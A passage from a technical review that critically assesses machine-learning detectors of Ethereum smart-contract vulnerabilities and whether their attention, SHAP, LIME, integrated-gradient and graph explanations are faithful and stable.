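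Tann and colleagues also report that the LSTM outperformed MAIAN, whose accuracy they give as 89%. But the 89% is the share of MAIAN's warnings that proved correct in a sample its developers checked, while the LSTM's 99.57% is its agreement with MAIAN's labels after known false alarms were removed.

The LSTM took about two seconds for a contract of 30,000 opcodes, while MAIAN took 18 minutes. The LSTM is faster partly because it processes only the first 1,600 opcodes, so it cannot detect a flaw that comes later. It also does not show where in the code a flaw lies, which Tann and colleagues list as a limitation.

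*ESCORT* (Lutz, Sendner and colleagues, 2021) raised the limit to 4,100 tokens, which covers more than 98.5% of its contracts. It uses a similar recurrent network, with a shared part meant to learn what bytecode looks like in general and a separate branch for each type of flaw. Its average F1 score was 95% on six types, again with labels from analysis tools. To detect a new type of flaw, a developer trains only a new branch. Adding two types this way took 2 hours 43 minutes, compared with 4 hours 46 minutes for training from scratch, and gave F1 scores of 92% and 93%.

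The description of how the 93,497 contracts were collected mentions no removal of duplicates, so copies of training contracts may have raised ESCORT's scores.

Lutz and colleagues describe ESCORT as more interpretable than its predecessors because it gives a probability for each kind of flaw. An auditor can use these probabilities to decide which flaws to look for, but they don't show where in the code to look.

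### What MAIAN means by a greedy contract

MAIAN also supplied VASCOT's labels. Nikolić, Kolluri and colleagues (2018) built the tool, described in *Finding The Greedy, Prodigal, and Suicidal Contracts at Scale*, to find faults that may appear only over several calls. A prodigal contract gives ether to strangers, a suicidal one lets anybody destroy it, and a greedy one accepts ether but can never release it.

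MAIAN follows up to three calls in a row and abandons a path after 60 jumps. It flags a contract as greedy if none of the paths it explored sends ether out, so it also flags contracts that can send ether out only through paths it didn't explore. For the other two faults, MAIAN can confirm a warning by replaying the attack on a private copy of the blockchain. This does not work for greedy contracts, because a single run cannot show that every possible run fails to release the ether.

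Nikolić and colleagues used a simpler check instead. They counted a greedy warning as correct if the contract accepts ether and its bytecode contains none of the instructions CALL, DELEGATECALL and SUICIDE (now called SELFDESTRUCT). Of 1,058 distinct flagged contracts without these instructions, 1,057 accepted ether. Another 466 flagged contracts contained at least one of the three. They read the source code of the 25 for which it was available and found that none was truly greedy. They estimate that 69% of all greedy warnings are correct.

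### Building the 2022 set

Balci and colleagues downloaded 16,363 contracts with public source code from the first four months of 2022. They labelled them with an updated copy of MAIAN and ran the flagged contracts on a private copy of the blockchain to remove false alarms. After they also removed duplicates and contracts with two labels, 1,915 remained, 1,202 safe and 713 greedy. The paper's abstract gives the size of this newer set as 16,469, but that is the size of the older set, which has 8,469 flawed contracts from the collection of Tann and colleagues and 8,000 safe ones. For the tests across years, they kept only the 5,801 greedy contracts and the 8,000 safe ones from the older set, so that both sets contained the same fault.

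The labels of the 2022 set raise two doubts. Balci and colleagues do not explain how they confirmed that a contract was greedy by running it, which Nikolić and colleagues had said could not be done. The counts are also hard to follow, because MAIAN's flags (8,559 suicidal, 7,803 greedy and one prodigal) add up to exactly the 16,363 contracts downloaded. Unless many contracts carried two flags, the 1,202 safe ones have no obvious source.

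### Good scores within a period, poor ones across periods

The table gives each detector's accuracy and the share of greedy contracts it caught. The LSTM follows the approach of Tann and colleagues, and Balci and colleagues retrained it on the same data as VASCOT.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy of always answering "safe" | Accuracy, LSTM | Accuracy, VASCOT | Greedy caught, LSTM | Greedy caught, VASCOT |
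|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2022 | 63% | 88% | 95% | 83% | 89% |
| to 2017 | to 2017 | 58% | 98% | 97% | 97% | 96% |
| to 2017 | 2022 | 63% | 48% | 64% | 83% | 60% |
| 2022 | to 2017 | 58% | 64% | 64% | 15% | 21% |

When trained and tested on contracts from one period, both detectors look ready for use. VASCOT scores clearly higher on the 2022 contracts, although that test had only 326 of them. The LSTM scores slightly higher on the older contracts, and when Balci and colleagues added the suicidal and prodigal contracts, it had the higher F1 score for every fault. They attribute this lead to overfitting. But these scores are on held-out contracts, where overfitting normally lowers a model's score. Overfitting could raise the scores if the test set contained near-copies of training contracts, which removing exact duplicates would miss.

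The detectors trained on older contracts were then tested on the newer ones. The LSTM flagged about 77% of all the contracts, catching most of the greedy ones but also wrongly flagging 73% of the safe ones. VASCOT's errors were more evenly split between greedy and safe contracts. Abdelaziz and Hobor's measure for long contracts, which averages the share of greedy contracts caught and the share of safe contracts passed, gives VASCOT 63.5%, the LSTM 55% and a detector that always gives the same answer 50%. Some of what VASCOT learned carried over to the 2022 contracts, but not enough to make it very useful.

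In the reverse direction, both detectors classified almost every contract as safe. The LSTM's few warnings were correct 94% of the time, but it missed 85% of the greedy contracts.

There was no sign of this drop during training. The detectors trained on old contracts had scored 98% on a validation set of held-back contracts from the same period, shortly before they fell to 64% and 48%.

### Why the detectors did not carry over

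Balci and colleagues suggest several causes. Contracts have grown longer, from an average of about 1,500 opcodes in the older set to around 6,000 among the flagged contracts from 2022, and self-attention may handle the added length better than an LSTM. Some old faults have become rare as developers learned to avoid them. In the reverse test, the training set was also small, at 1,915 contracts.

The samples printed in the two papers suggest that a difference in format may be another cause. Tann and colleagues' samples begin with tokens such as 60 60 52, which are instructions without the numbers they push. The 2022 samples include the numbers and begin 60 80 60 40 52. Balci and colleagues took their older flawed contracts from Tann and colleagues' collection, and their tokenizer found 150 distinct tokens in some inputs and 270 in others, as expected if both formats were present. They do not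 mention converting either set. If they did not, part of the drop in accuracy and part of the growth in length would come from the formatting rather than from changes in contracts over time.

Compilers have changed. In the older samples, the dispatcher isolates the hash of the requested function with a division. In the 2022 samples it uses SHR, an instruction that Ethereum added in 2019, so it was absent from the 2017 contracts used to train earlier detectors. The way greedy contracts arise has changed too. Early versions of Solidity let every function accept ether by default, while newer compilers reject ether unless the developer marks a function as payable. Nikolić and colleagues show a greedy contract that does nothing except store a number and an address, and it accepts ether only because its developer used an old compiler. Many early greedy contracts were probably small programs whose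 developers had not thought about ether, and a detector could have learned to recognise that type.

The detectors could have learned a stable rule instead. Among greedy contracts, Tann and colleagues kept only those without CALL, DELEGATECALL or SUICIDE, so a greedy contract in the older set is one that accepts ether and lacks all three instructions. A short script could check this for contracts from any year. If the 2022 labels rest on the same test, a detector that had learned the rule should have kept most of its accuracy, unless the format interfered.

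Easier cues are available to VASCOT. A contract that refuses ether can't be greedy, and when no function accepts ether, recent compilers put the CALLVALUE check at the start of the code, as the bytes 34 80 15. Balci and colleagues print the opening bytes of nine contracts from the 2022 set. None of the four greedy ones has the check. Of the five safe ones, two have it, two begin by pushing their own address, as Solidity libraries do, and the fifth starts like the greedy ones. Two of the greedy contracts have the same 28 printed bytes, so they may come from one template. Nine contracts are too few to prove that VASCOT used any of these cues, but an explainer could test whether it did. Balci and colleagues leave explaining the model to future work.

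One remedy is to train the model in stages over time. *Frequency-Aware Continual Learning for Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection with Large Language Models* (2026) divides contracts into consecutive periods and trains on one period after another, aiming to preserve what the model learned earlier. Its setup also accounts for the fact that nobody can label a type of flaw before its discovery. Lutz and colleagues had proposed a version that needs less computation, in which a developer retrains ESCORT's branches on newly labelled contracts and leaves the shared part alone. They tested this only for new types of flaw. If the compiler's basic routines change, the outdated knowledge is in the shared part, and retraining the branches may not be enough. Not every detector performs badly on newer contracts. *SEASONED* (2025), which looks for exploiter contracts, reached an F1 score of 93% after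 training on the oldest tenth of its data.

A stronger sequence model may not help either. *A Comparison of Machine Learning Techniques for Ethereum Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection* (Rizzo, Ressi and colleagues, 2024) compared ten methods on 551 contracts with manually verified labels. On bytecode with fine-grained labels, an LSTM and CodeBERT, a transformer pre-trained on program code, both scored an F1 of 74%, while a random forest using only weighted term counts scored 80%. With coarser labels, the methods scored about the same. Large models may need more data than this to perform at their best.

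### Adding control flow: SmartBugBert

*SmartBugBert* (Bu, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines a sequence model with fragments of the control-flow graph. It represents each contract partly by 80 opcode frequencies, weighted so that opcodes used in fewer contracts count for more. It also uses the output of BERT, a 24-layer transformer that processes a fragment of the graph as a sequence of opcodes. LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees, makes the final prediction from both.

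Using 6,157 contracts, four fifths of them for training, SmartBugBert reached a precision of 90.62%, a recall of 91.76% and an F1 score of 91.19%. F1 was 67.26% with opcode frequencies alone and 86.76% with fragments alone. The gain was largest for reentrancy, which depends on the order of operations, something frequency counts don't capture. Precision for reentrancy rose from 55% with frequencies to 88% with both frequencies and fragments.

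Rules choose the fragments that BERT receives. If the labelling has traced a flaw to a particular function, Bu and colleagues find that function's blocks through the hash of its name and parameter types. For contracts without public source, they look for a block with SELFDESTRUCT, a block with TIMESTAMP, a call followed by a change to storage, or any arithmetic instruction. Because the rules select suspicious code, an auditor would find it in every fragment, but that wouldn't show which part of the fragment BERT relied on or whether the fragment changed the verdict.

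The rules also cast doubt on the scores. Bu and colleagues discarded every contract without public source, so all 6,157 they kept qualified for the first method, which uses the labels to locate the fragment. If they prepared the test contracts in the same way, the inputs gave the model a hint about the correct labels. They also removed every contract in which the labelling tools had found no flaw. SmartBugBert therefore learned to tell four kinds of flaw apart but never had to recognise a safe contract, so its precision does not show how many false alarms it would raise on the open blockchain.

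The comparison with Oyente, which scored 44%, is not much help because Oyente supplied the labels for two of the four flaws and does not check for self-destruction.

### Attention weights as explanations

A transformer calculates an attention weight for every token, so the bytecode can be coloured by weight and presented as an explanation of the model's verdict. Researchers have argued since 2019 over whether such explanations are faithful. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) took trained text classifiers and, for each input, searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the model's own but left the output almost unchanged. They found such weights for many inputs. They argued that if very different weights lead to the same verdict, each set is an equally plausible explanation of it.

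A reply, *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), objects that Jain and Wallace detached the attention weights from the parameters that compute them and adjusted the weights separately for each input, so a trained model might never produce them. A stricter test trains a second complete model to match the first model's predictions while keeping its attention weights as different as possible. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that this produced different weights for text classification, but not for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Whether a model can make the same predictions with different attention weights therefore seems to depend on the task. Detecting a flaw is a classification task, the kind for which the test produced different weights, but neither Balci and colleagues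 nor Bu and colleagues ran such a test on bytecode.

More recent work relies less on attention to explain a model's output. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) concludes that raw attention maps are unreliable as causal explanations, though people still find them useful for debugging. In *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers*, Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) accept that attention weights do not directly determine the output and use them as one input to other explanation methods.

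The closest evidence from vulnerability detection concerns source code, including C and C++ functions from BigVul. Pintore, Piras and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models*, scored each line of a flawed function by its influence on the verdict and measured the overlap with the flawed lines, using a graded version of IoU. They computed the scores with raw attention, which they consider often unreliable, and with two more elaborate attribution methods. Lines without any flaw consistently influenced the detectors. For example, CodeBERT correctly flagged a function whose flaw was on line 4, but lines 3 and 5 drove the prediction, though an auditor would probably find that flaw anyway.

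VASCOT's design makes its weights even harder to interpret. Self-attention mixes information from the whole window into each position's vector before the pooling layer assigns weights, so a high weight on one byte may reflect something elsewhere in the window. The weights also add up to 1 within each window, so even a window that contributed nothing to the verdict appears to have important tokens.

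Changing the model and measuring the effect gives better evidence. *Dissecting the Black Box* (2026), a study of how language models detect vulnerable code, combines attention patterns with such interventions. One replaces the activity of chosen layers with its average over the data set. Another switches off the neurons that respond most selectively to flawed code and measures the effect on accuracy. A simple first experiment for VASCOT could be to mask the opening check for ether in the 2022 contracts and count how many verdicts change.

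Better attention weights would not explain why a contract is greedy. A greedy contract accepts ether but lacks an instruction to send it out, and attention can highlight only tokens that are present. Even if VASCOT had learned the correct rule, its weights would have to fall on other code, perhaps the code that accepts the ether. An auditor would learn more from being told that adding a way to withdraw the ether would reverse the verdict.

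## Scoring opcodes: SHAP and integrated gradients on contract detectors

Scores over opcode counts might identify an instruction that a contract lacks, which attention weights cannot do. A count-based detector receives one number per opcode, including a zero for each absent one, and an explainer can in principle score a zero like any other value. Such detectors can also be accurate. *PhishingHook* (De Rosa, Queyrut and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 ways of recognising phishing contracts from bytecode, and a random forest on plain opcode counts beat every language and vision model tested.

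Researchers usually explain these detectors by attribution, which divides the detector's score among the opcodes. This is easy if each opcode adds a fixed amount to the score, but harder when two opcodes matter only together. The common methods handle that case differently.

### Dividing one verdict between two opcodes

Suppose a detector's base score for reentrancy, with no information about a contract's code, is 0.1. Given only the CALL count, the score rises to 0.2. Given only the SSTORE count, it stays at 0.1. Given both, it rises to 0.9. The explainer has to divide the 0.8 increase between the two counts.

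The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. It adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much the score rises when each one arrives. If CALL comes first, it adds 0.1 and SSTORE then adds 0.7. If SSTORE comes first, it adds nothing and CALL then adds 0.8. CALL's average is 0.45 and SSTORE's is 0.35, which together make up the full 0.8. For n features the formula is:

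φ_i = sum over all sets S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here v(S) is the detector's score when it receives only the features in S, and the first bracket is the share of feature orderings in which exactly those features come before i.

In this example, 0.7 of the 0.8 appears only when both opcodes are present, and the Shapley value splits that part evenly, which hides the interaction. A detector that always added 0.45 for CALL and 0.35 for SSTORE would get the same explanation, but removing SSTORE would leave it with a score of 0.55, compared with 0.2 for the detector above.

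With 140 opcodes, the Shapley sum covers about 10^42 sets of opcodes, too many to compute directly. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, is a family of faster methods, most of them approximate. A trained detector can't run with a feature missing, so SHAP typically substitutes values from other contracts. The base score is then the average prediction over those contracts.

Integrated gradients starts from a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of information, such as a contract in which every count is zero. It moves from the baseline to the real input in small steps and measures at each step how strongly the score reacts to each count:

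IG_i = (x_i − b_i) × average of ∂F/∂x_i along the straight line from b to x

Here x is the input, b the baseline and F the detector's score. The function F = 0.1 + 0.1c + 0.7cs, where c and s are the counts of CALL and SSTORE, reproduces the four scores above. With an all-zero baseline, the average slopes are 0.45 for CALL and 0.35 for SSTORE, which match the Shapley values. If the baseline contains one CALL, however, CALL gets an attribution of 0 and SSTORE gets 0.7. An all-zero baseline also gives every absent opcode an attribution of zero, because its count is zero in both the baseline and the input, so the method loses the advantage counts have over attention. Gradient SHAP, a related method, uses gradients to approximate Shapley values.

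LIME takes another route. It generates random variations of the input, runs the detector on them, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to variations close to the original. The weight is e^(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original and σ is a width that the user or the software chooses. The width matters a great deal here:

| Method and setting | CALL | SSTORE |
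|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline with neither opcode | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline with one CALL | 0 | 0.70 |
| LIME, all four variations weighted equally | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| LIME, variation without either opcode ignored | 0.80 | 0.70 |

All five rows are correctly calculated for the same detector and contract, so an explanation means little without the settings used to produce it.

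### Counts cannot show the order

The faulty and corrected versions of the bank's withdrawal function have the same opcode counts, so a detector that receives only counts must return the same verdict for both. Shapley values, integrated gradients and LIME depend only on the detector and the input, so their scores are also the same for both versions, apart from LIME's random sampling. An explainer that highlights CALL and SSTORE in the faulty contract will probably impress an auditor, but it would highlight them just as strongly in the corrected one, so no score over counts can point to reentrancy.

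Attribution over sequences does not have this restriction, because each score belongs to a position in the code. Tahir's doctoral thesis, *Bytecode-based Image Analysis for Security Vulnerability Detection in Ethereum Smart Contracts*, applies integrated gradients to a network that reads the opcode sequence and detects reentrancy with 97% accuracy. The network receives each opcode as a colour. Integrated gradients multiplies by the input's distance from the baseline, so with a black baseline, opcodes with dark colours would tend to get low scores. Tahir assigned the colours at random for an image-based detector in the same thesis.

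### Four detectors with attributions

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2023) present Greedeeptector, a detector of greedy contracts, in *Malicious Contract Detection for Blockchain Network Using Lightweight Deep Learning*. Greedy contracts are flawed rather than malicious, despite the paper's title. *An Explainable AI Model for the Detecting Malicious Smart Contracts* (Surendran, 2025) covers contracts written to attack others. *Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection Based on Expert Pattern and Explainable Machine Learning* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers four kinds of flaw, and its method is the only one here that needs Solidity source.

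| Study | Detects | Contracts | Input | Explainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | greedy contracts (vulnerable) | 14,716 | opcode counts from bytecode | integrated gradients, gradient SHAP |
| De Rosa and colleagues | phishing contracts (malicious) | 7,000 | opcode counts from bytecode | SHAP |
| Surendran | attacking contracts (malicious) | 139,594 | opcode counts cut to 0 or 1, from bytecode | LIME |
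| Tan and colleagues | four flaws (vulnerable) | 18,131 | source text, opcode paths, expert patterns | SHAP |

Greedeeptector was trained on MAIAN's labels, half of them greedy, and reached an F1 score of 92.6%. Its two explainers' lists of the eight most important opcodes share six entries for greedy contracts and six for benign ones. For greedy contracts, both rank JUMPI, the conditional jump, first and CALLVALUE in the top three. This agreement is encouraging but weak evidence that the explanations are faithful, since both methods use the gradients of the same network.

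Given the labels, it is odd that none of the four lists contains CALL, DELEGATECALL or SELFDESTRUCT, the opcodes MAIAN's developers looked for when checking a greedy warning. The network may have learned other cues, or frequent opcodes may crowd out rare ones, because integrated gradients multiplies by the count and a contract has far more jumps than calls. Kang and colleagues do not state their baseline, which makes this hard to settle. They suggest that JUMPI matters because greedy contracts use conditional jumps to bypass the code that handles ether. The JUMPI count can't support that reading, because it includes every conditional jump in the contract, even those in the dispatcher.

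They wanted a smaller detector, which led them to run the closest thing to a stability test in any of the four studies. The important opcodes varied somewhat between experiments, so they ran ten trials and kept the opcodes that recurred. Requiring an opcode to appear in about half the trials left 58 opcodes, and requiring all ten left 37. They do not say whether they retrained the network for each trial or only reran the explainers.

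Retraining on the 58 opcodes gave an F1 score of 92.3%, with 5,855 parameters instead of 15,297. This shows that those opcodes carry enough information to train a detector, but not that the original detector relied on them. Because opcode counts are correlated, 58 opcodes picked at random might have done nearly as well, and the study has no such control.

### Phishing, attackers and a table of weights

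PhishingHook's random forest was right 93.6% of the time. De Rosa and colleagues took the 3,458 distinct bytecodes among 17,455 contracts that Etherscan flagged as phishing, and added a similar number of unflagged contracts. They plotted the SHAP values of the 20 most influential opcodes for the 700 contracts in one test fold. Rare use of GAS, which reads how much of the transaction's computing budget remains, moved the prediction towards phishing, though by only 0.025 for one cluster of contracts.

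They argue that careful developers check the remaining gas before calling other contracts, while phishing contracts skip such checks. They also give a counterexample, a phishing contract that contains GAS and that the detector missed. But Solidity's compiler automatically inserts GAS before most external calls, so a low count may mean only that the contract makes few calls.

De Rosa and colleagues trained the forest 30 times during cross-validation, so they could have checked whether GAS keeps its rank from one copy to the next, but they show SHAP values from only one. They also trained it on contracts from four months and tested it on the following nine. Its performance declined only slightly, a much better result than VASCOT's over a longer gap. It is unknown whether the explanations also held up over those months.

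Surendran's data has 143 malicious contracts and 139,451 legitimate ones. To balance the training set, he used SMOTE, which creates artificial examples by interpolating between real ones. This expanded the malicious class in training from 93 real contracts to more than 138,000 examples. He then turned each count into a 1 if it reached a threshold and a 0 otherwise.

The best classifiers had a reported recall of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. At most about 50 real malicious contracts were left for testing, and no number of detections out of 50 gives 99%, so the recall figure probably averages the two classes or includes synthetic contracts. Even if these rates are accurate, the classifiers would produce about 1,400 false alarms and 140 correct warnings on the full collection.

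Surendran prints LIME's output for one malicious and one legitimate contract. In the malicious one, RETURNDATACOPY, which copies the data another contract returned, had reached its threshold and contributed 0.25 towards "malicious". In the legitimate one, it was below the threshold and contributed 0.24 towards "legitimate". RETURN contributed 0.21 in both cases, in opposite directions. The sizes of the scores barely depend on the contract, so LIME seems to be reporting a fixed weight for each opcode. His two best classifiers, logistic regression and a decision tree, can both be interpreted without an explainer.

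An auditor would learn from this explanation that a contract copies returned data at least 17 times, which is also true of many honest contracts that call others. Surendran did not test the explanations, but he warns that they may stop working as attackers' contracts change and the typical counts shift.

### Ranking kinds of evidence

Tan and colleagues score whole groups of features. The first group comes from the source code's text, the second contains opcode paths through the control-flow graph of the compiled source, and the third consists of expert patterns. For reentrancy, the patterns are three yes-or-no checks: whether a function sends ether with call.value, whether the code does arithmetic on the variable involved, and whether that variable appears again afterwards.

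Three groups form only eight subsets, so exact Shapley values can be computed. For reentrancy, the opcode paths ranked first, the expert patterns second and the source text last. Tan and colleagues think this makes sense because reentrancy depends on program structure. But the opcode paths contain everything the compiler emits, so the group's high score may come from the order of CALL and SSTORE or from code patterns typical of an old compiler. The ranking also doesn't show an auditor where a vulnerability is, because it describes the detector in general.

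Tan and colleagues' only check was to retrain without the source text, and accuracy did not fall. This result is less informative than it seems, because all three groups describe the same program. Suppose two groups carry identical information and either one alone raises the score from 0.1 to 0.9. Each gets a Shapley value of 0.4, but dropping either one leaves the score at 0.9. They do not report results from dropping the opcode paths instead.

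Their headline accuracy of 95.2% for reentrancy is also inconsistent with their error rates. They report false alarms on 10.9% of the safe contracts and misses on 13.8% of the vulnerable ones, so accuracy cannot exceed about 89%. The 95.2% may be precision, the share of warnings that are correct.

### Scams and exploiters

Detectors of malicious contracts often add features from blockchain records, and SHAP then tends to rank those features highly. In *Explainable Ponzi Schemes Detection on Ethereum* (2023), the most important features include the number of incoming transactions and the contract's lifetime, which is typically short for a Ponzi scheme. The effect of a short lifetime varied widely among contracts with few incoming transactions, so these two features interact, as CALL and SSTORE do. *X-SPIDE* (Pennella, Pinelli and Galletta, 2025) combines transaction history with bytecode for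 7,446 contracts, 880 of them Ponzi schemes, and uses Shapley values to study the detector's correct and incorrect predictions.

*LookAhead* (2024), which looks for contracts that attackers have prepared, comes closest to comparing explanations across models. The three most important features of its best model were the average number of token calls, whether the source was public, and whether the deployer's money came from an anonymous source. All three also ranked in the top ten for the other models, which is somewhat reassuring, though a top-ten ranking is a loose standard.

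### How stable the scores are

The literature often treats these scores as a source of trust. *Ai-Driven Vulnerability Analysis in Smart Contracts* (2025), a survey, recommends SHAP and LIME partly to build developers' confidence. None of the four studies in the table measured how much its explanations change when the detector is retrained, and none removed the highlighted features and reran the *same* detector, as PS and PN require. Outside blockchain research, according to a review cited in *When Does Shapley-Guided Ensembling Help?* (2026), more than 80% of studies on financial fraud used predictive accuracy as a proxy for the quality of the explanations. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) cites earlier attacks that made LIME and SHAP give arbitrary explanations.

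The closest evidence on the stability of explanations comes from a different task, predicting which files of a Java program contain bugs. In *An Empirical Study on the Stability of Explainable Software Defect Prediction*, Shin, Aleithan and colleagues used 32 releases of nine open-source projects and described each file by software metrics, such as complexity and development history. They trained pairs of models that differed in one respect, explained both models' predictions for the same file, and counted how many of the ten highest-ranked metrics the two explanations shared.

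They tested two explainers, BreakDown and a version of LIME tuned to give the same answer when rerun on the same model. BreakDown is a relative of SHAP that adds features in a single order instead of averaging over all orders. In the two-opcode example, it would give CALL 0.1 and SSTORE 0.7 if it added CALL first. The last row of the table comes from an earlier version of the study, *Explainable Software Defect Prediction* (2021).

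| Difference between the two models | Shared top-ten metrics, LIME | Shared top-ten metrics, BreakDown |
|---|---|---|
| Training data rebalanced or not | 61% | 71% |
| Learning algorithm | 56% | 64% |
| Release used for training | 52% | 59% |
| Project used for training | 48% | 51% |

These figures are worse than they look because only 22 to 27 metrics remained after redundant ones were removed, so two random lists of ten would share 37% to 45% of their metrics on average. The top of the ranking was more stable. When Shin and colleagues compared the five highest-ranked metrics with and without rebalancing, LIME's lists shared 52%, against about 20% by chance.

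Shin and colleagues conclude that the explainers are unreliable, and their small survey suggests that readers notice the differences between explanations. But LIME had been tuned to give consistent explanations when rerun on the same model, so much of the variation probably comes from differences between the models. If so, faithful explanations would have to differ too.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to contracts, but the setups are similar. Surendran rebalanced his data with SMOTE, one of the five rebalancing methods in the Java study, and tried several learning algorithms. Rankings of opcode counts may well be less stable than rankings of the Java metrics, because none of the count-based studies describes removing redundant features first, and two opcodes that always occur together can swap places in a ranking without changing the detector's prediction.

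In the 2021 version, Shin and colleagues also traced 90 files that a model had correctly flagged to their bug reports and patches, and found no explanation that matched the cause of the bug. One file, ActiveMQConnection.java, had a wrongly used variable and an incorrect condition. Its explanation was a ranked list of metrics for the whole file, and no such metric could have identified either mistake.

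## A reentrancy detector examined twice: by explanation in 2023, by inspection in 2026

Scores on a graph can be more precise than metrics for a whole file, because a node can stand for a single call or variable. Two teams have examined the basis for verdicts from one family of graph detectors, all built to find reentrancy in Solidity source. In 2023 one team ran an explainer on a detector from this family. In 2026 another team read and tested the code that builds the graphs for another detector in the family.

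### Two networks that read the same kind of graph

*Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection Using Graph Neural Networks* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) presented both detectors at the artificial-intelligence conference IJCAI. Each checks one function at a time, using a graph much smaller than a control-flow graph. Major nodes represent the calls relevant to the flaw, such as call.value, the Solidity expression that sends ether, and secondary nodes represent important variables, such as a user's balance. A fallback node represents the code that runs when an attacker's contract receives ether. Every edge has a type and a number for its place in the order of execution, so the graph can record that the bank pays before it updates the balance.

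Before passing a graph to either network, Zhuang and colleagues remove the secondary and fallback nodes and add their features to the nearest major node. This step raised the F1 score on reentrancy by 4.0 points for one network and 2.4 for the other.

The networks differ in how they use the edges. The degree-free graph convolutional network (DR-GCN) computes each layer as

X′ = σ((A² + I) X W)

Here X holds the numbers describing each node, A records which nodes an edge connects, I is the identity matrix, W holds the learned weights and σ is a simple non-linear function. A² lets a node receive information from nodes two steps away. The formula leaves out the order and type of the edges, though the merged features keep some of the order by separating the variables that lead to a call from those that follow it. The temporal message propagation network (TMP) instead passes information along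 one edge at a time, in the order of execution.

For reentrancy, TMP reached an F1 score of 78.1%, DR-GCN 76.4%, and an ordinary graph network 74.2%. Securify, the best of four rule-based tools, scored 53.6%. Zhuang and colleagues attribute TMP's lead to its use of edge order.

The later examinations each concern one of the two networks. Messi-Q, the GitHub account that publishes *GNNSCVulDetector*, describes it in the README as an implementation of TMP. DR-GCN has a separate project, *GraphDeeSmartContract*. A copy kept by shawnwbts includes 1,671 ready-made reentrancy graphs, the same number as in the 2023 study. The 2026 study used 6,200 graphs. Its findings about TMP's graph builder may or may not apply to the graphs DR-GCN was trained on.

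### How Illuminati scores a graph

*ILLUMINATI* (He, Ji and Huang, 2023) presents a post-hoc explainer for graph networks used in security. The only access it needs to the network is the feedback from running it on altered inputs. It scores edges, nodes and attributes (the individual features that describe a node), whereas earlier explainers scored mainly edges or mainly nodes.

It starts by attaching an adjustable weight, called a mask, to every edge and to every attribute of every node. It multiplies the graph by these weights, runs the trained detector, and adjusts the weights to make the original verdict as probable as possible:

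minimise −log P(y | E × σ(m), X × σ(n))

Here y is the original verdict, E the edges, X the attributes, m and n their masks, and σ a function that maps each mask value to a weight between 0 and 1. The detector's training data had no edges with fractional weights, so Illuminati pushes many of the edge weights to exactly 0 or 1 while learning the masks.

Illuminati then scores the nodes. It takes the geometric mean of a node's attribute scores and multiplies it by the score of each outgoing edge, which gives the importance of the message sent along that edge. A node's own score is the larger of two values, one for the messages it sends and one for those it receives. Suppose the payment node has two attributes, scored 0.9 and 0.4, whose geometric mean is 0.6. If its only outgoing edge scores 0.5, its outgoing message scores 0.3. If a message arriving from the balance variable scores 0.72, the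 payment node scores 0.72, rather than the 0.3 it would get from outgoing messages alone.

He and colleagues trained DR-GCN on 1,340 of the reentrancy graphs and explained its verdicts on the other 331, where it was 92.6% accurate. They kept the highest-scoring half of each graph's nodes and checked whether the verdict stayed the same, then did the same with the other half. The two results correspond to the PS and PN used for other explainers.

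| Explainer | PS: top half alone keeps the verdict | PN: verdict changes without the top half |
|---|---|---|
| Illuminati | 93.4% | 48.3% |
| PGExplainer | 84.9% | 27.8% |
| GNNExplainer | 81.3% | 36.9% |
| PGM-Explainer | 61.3% | 23.9% |

Illuminati leads on both measures, but only when it uses both edge and attribute masks. Its PS fell to 83.4% with edge scores alone and to 67.4% with attribute scores alone. The often-quoted 87.6% is an average over reentrancy, infinite loops in contracts, and three flaws in C code.

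He and colleagues report that this detector labels an empty graph vulnerable. An explanation with no nodes would therefore be sufficient for any contract it flags, so a high PS means little for those contracts. The same default lowers PN, because deleting code pushes the detector towards the vulnerable verdict that the deletion was meant to reverse. Sufficiency is a real test only for contracts judged safe. For those, Illuminati needed an average of 2.0 out of 4.9 nodes to keep the verdict, slightly fewer than PGExplainer (2.1) and GNNExplainer (2.2).

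### Two warnings explained

He and colleagues show Illuminati's output for two reentrant functions that DR-GCN correctly flagged. In one, the code assigns a new value only after checking that the payment went through. Illuminati highlighted that part of the graph, and they conclude that the detector had located the flaw.

The other function has the same flaw, but the highlight covered only an if condition and the payment that follows it, omitting the late update that helps make the function vulnerable. To find out why, He and colleagues looked at the safe counterpart, in which the update comes before the payment. In its graph, the variable from the condition no longer connects directly to the payment. They suspect that the detector had learned this difference between the graphs, and they conclude more generally that such models "have learned some artifacts" of their training data.

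I would give this reading only a little weight, because they do not report running the detector on the safe version or say how many of the 331 explanations had the same problem. An auditor who followed the highlight to the payment would probably have noticed the late update anyway.

A further doubt is that the printed probabilities give the highlighted parts of both functions the same score, 0.659. DR-GCN gave the first function a 0.991 probability of being vulnerable, which fell by 0.332 when only the highlighted part remained. The second function's probability was 0.845 and fell by 0.186. The match could be a coincidence, or the two highlighted parts could look identical to the detector. The score could also be close to what the detector gives when it has very little input, since it classifies even an empty graph as vulnerable. In that case, neither example would show what the detector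 relied on, including the one that seems to locate the flaw. Comparing these scores with the score of an empty graph would show whether this is the case.

### What the graph builder leaves out

In *Pre-Model Representation Failures in GNN-Based Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection* (August 2026), Hondi, Nwishienyi and colleagues examined the step before the network. They rebuilt the old software environment that GNNSCVulDetector needs, retrained the detector on 4,948 graphs and validated it on 1,252.

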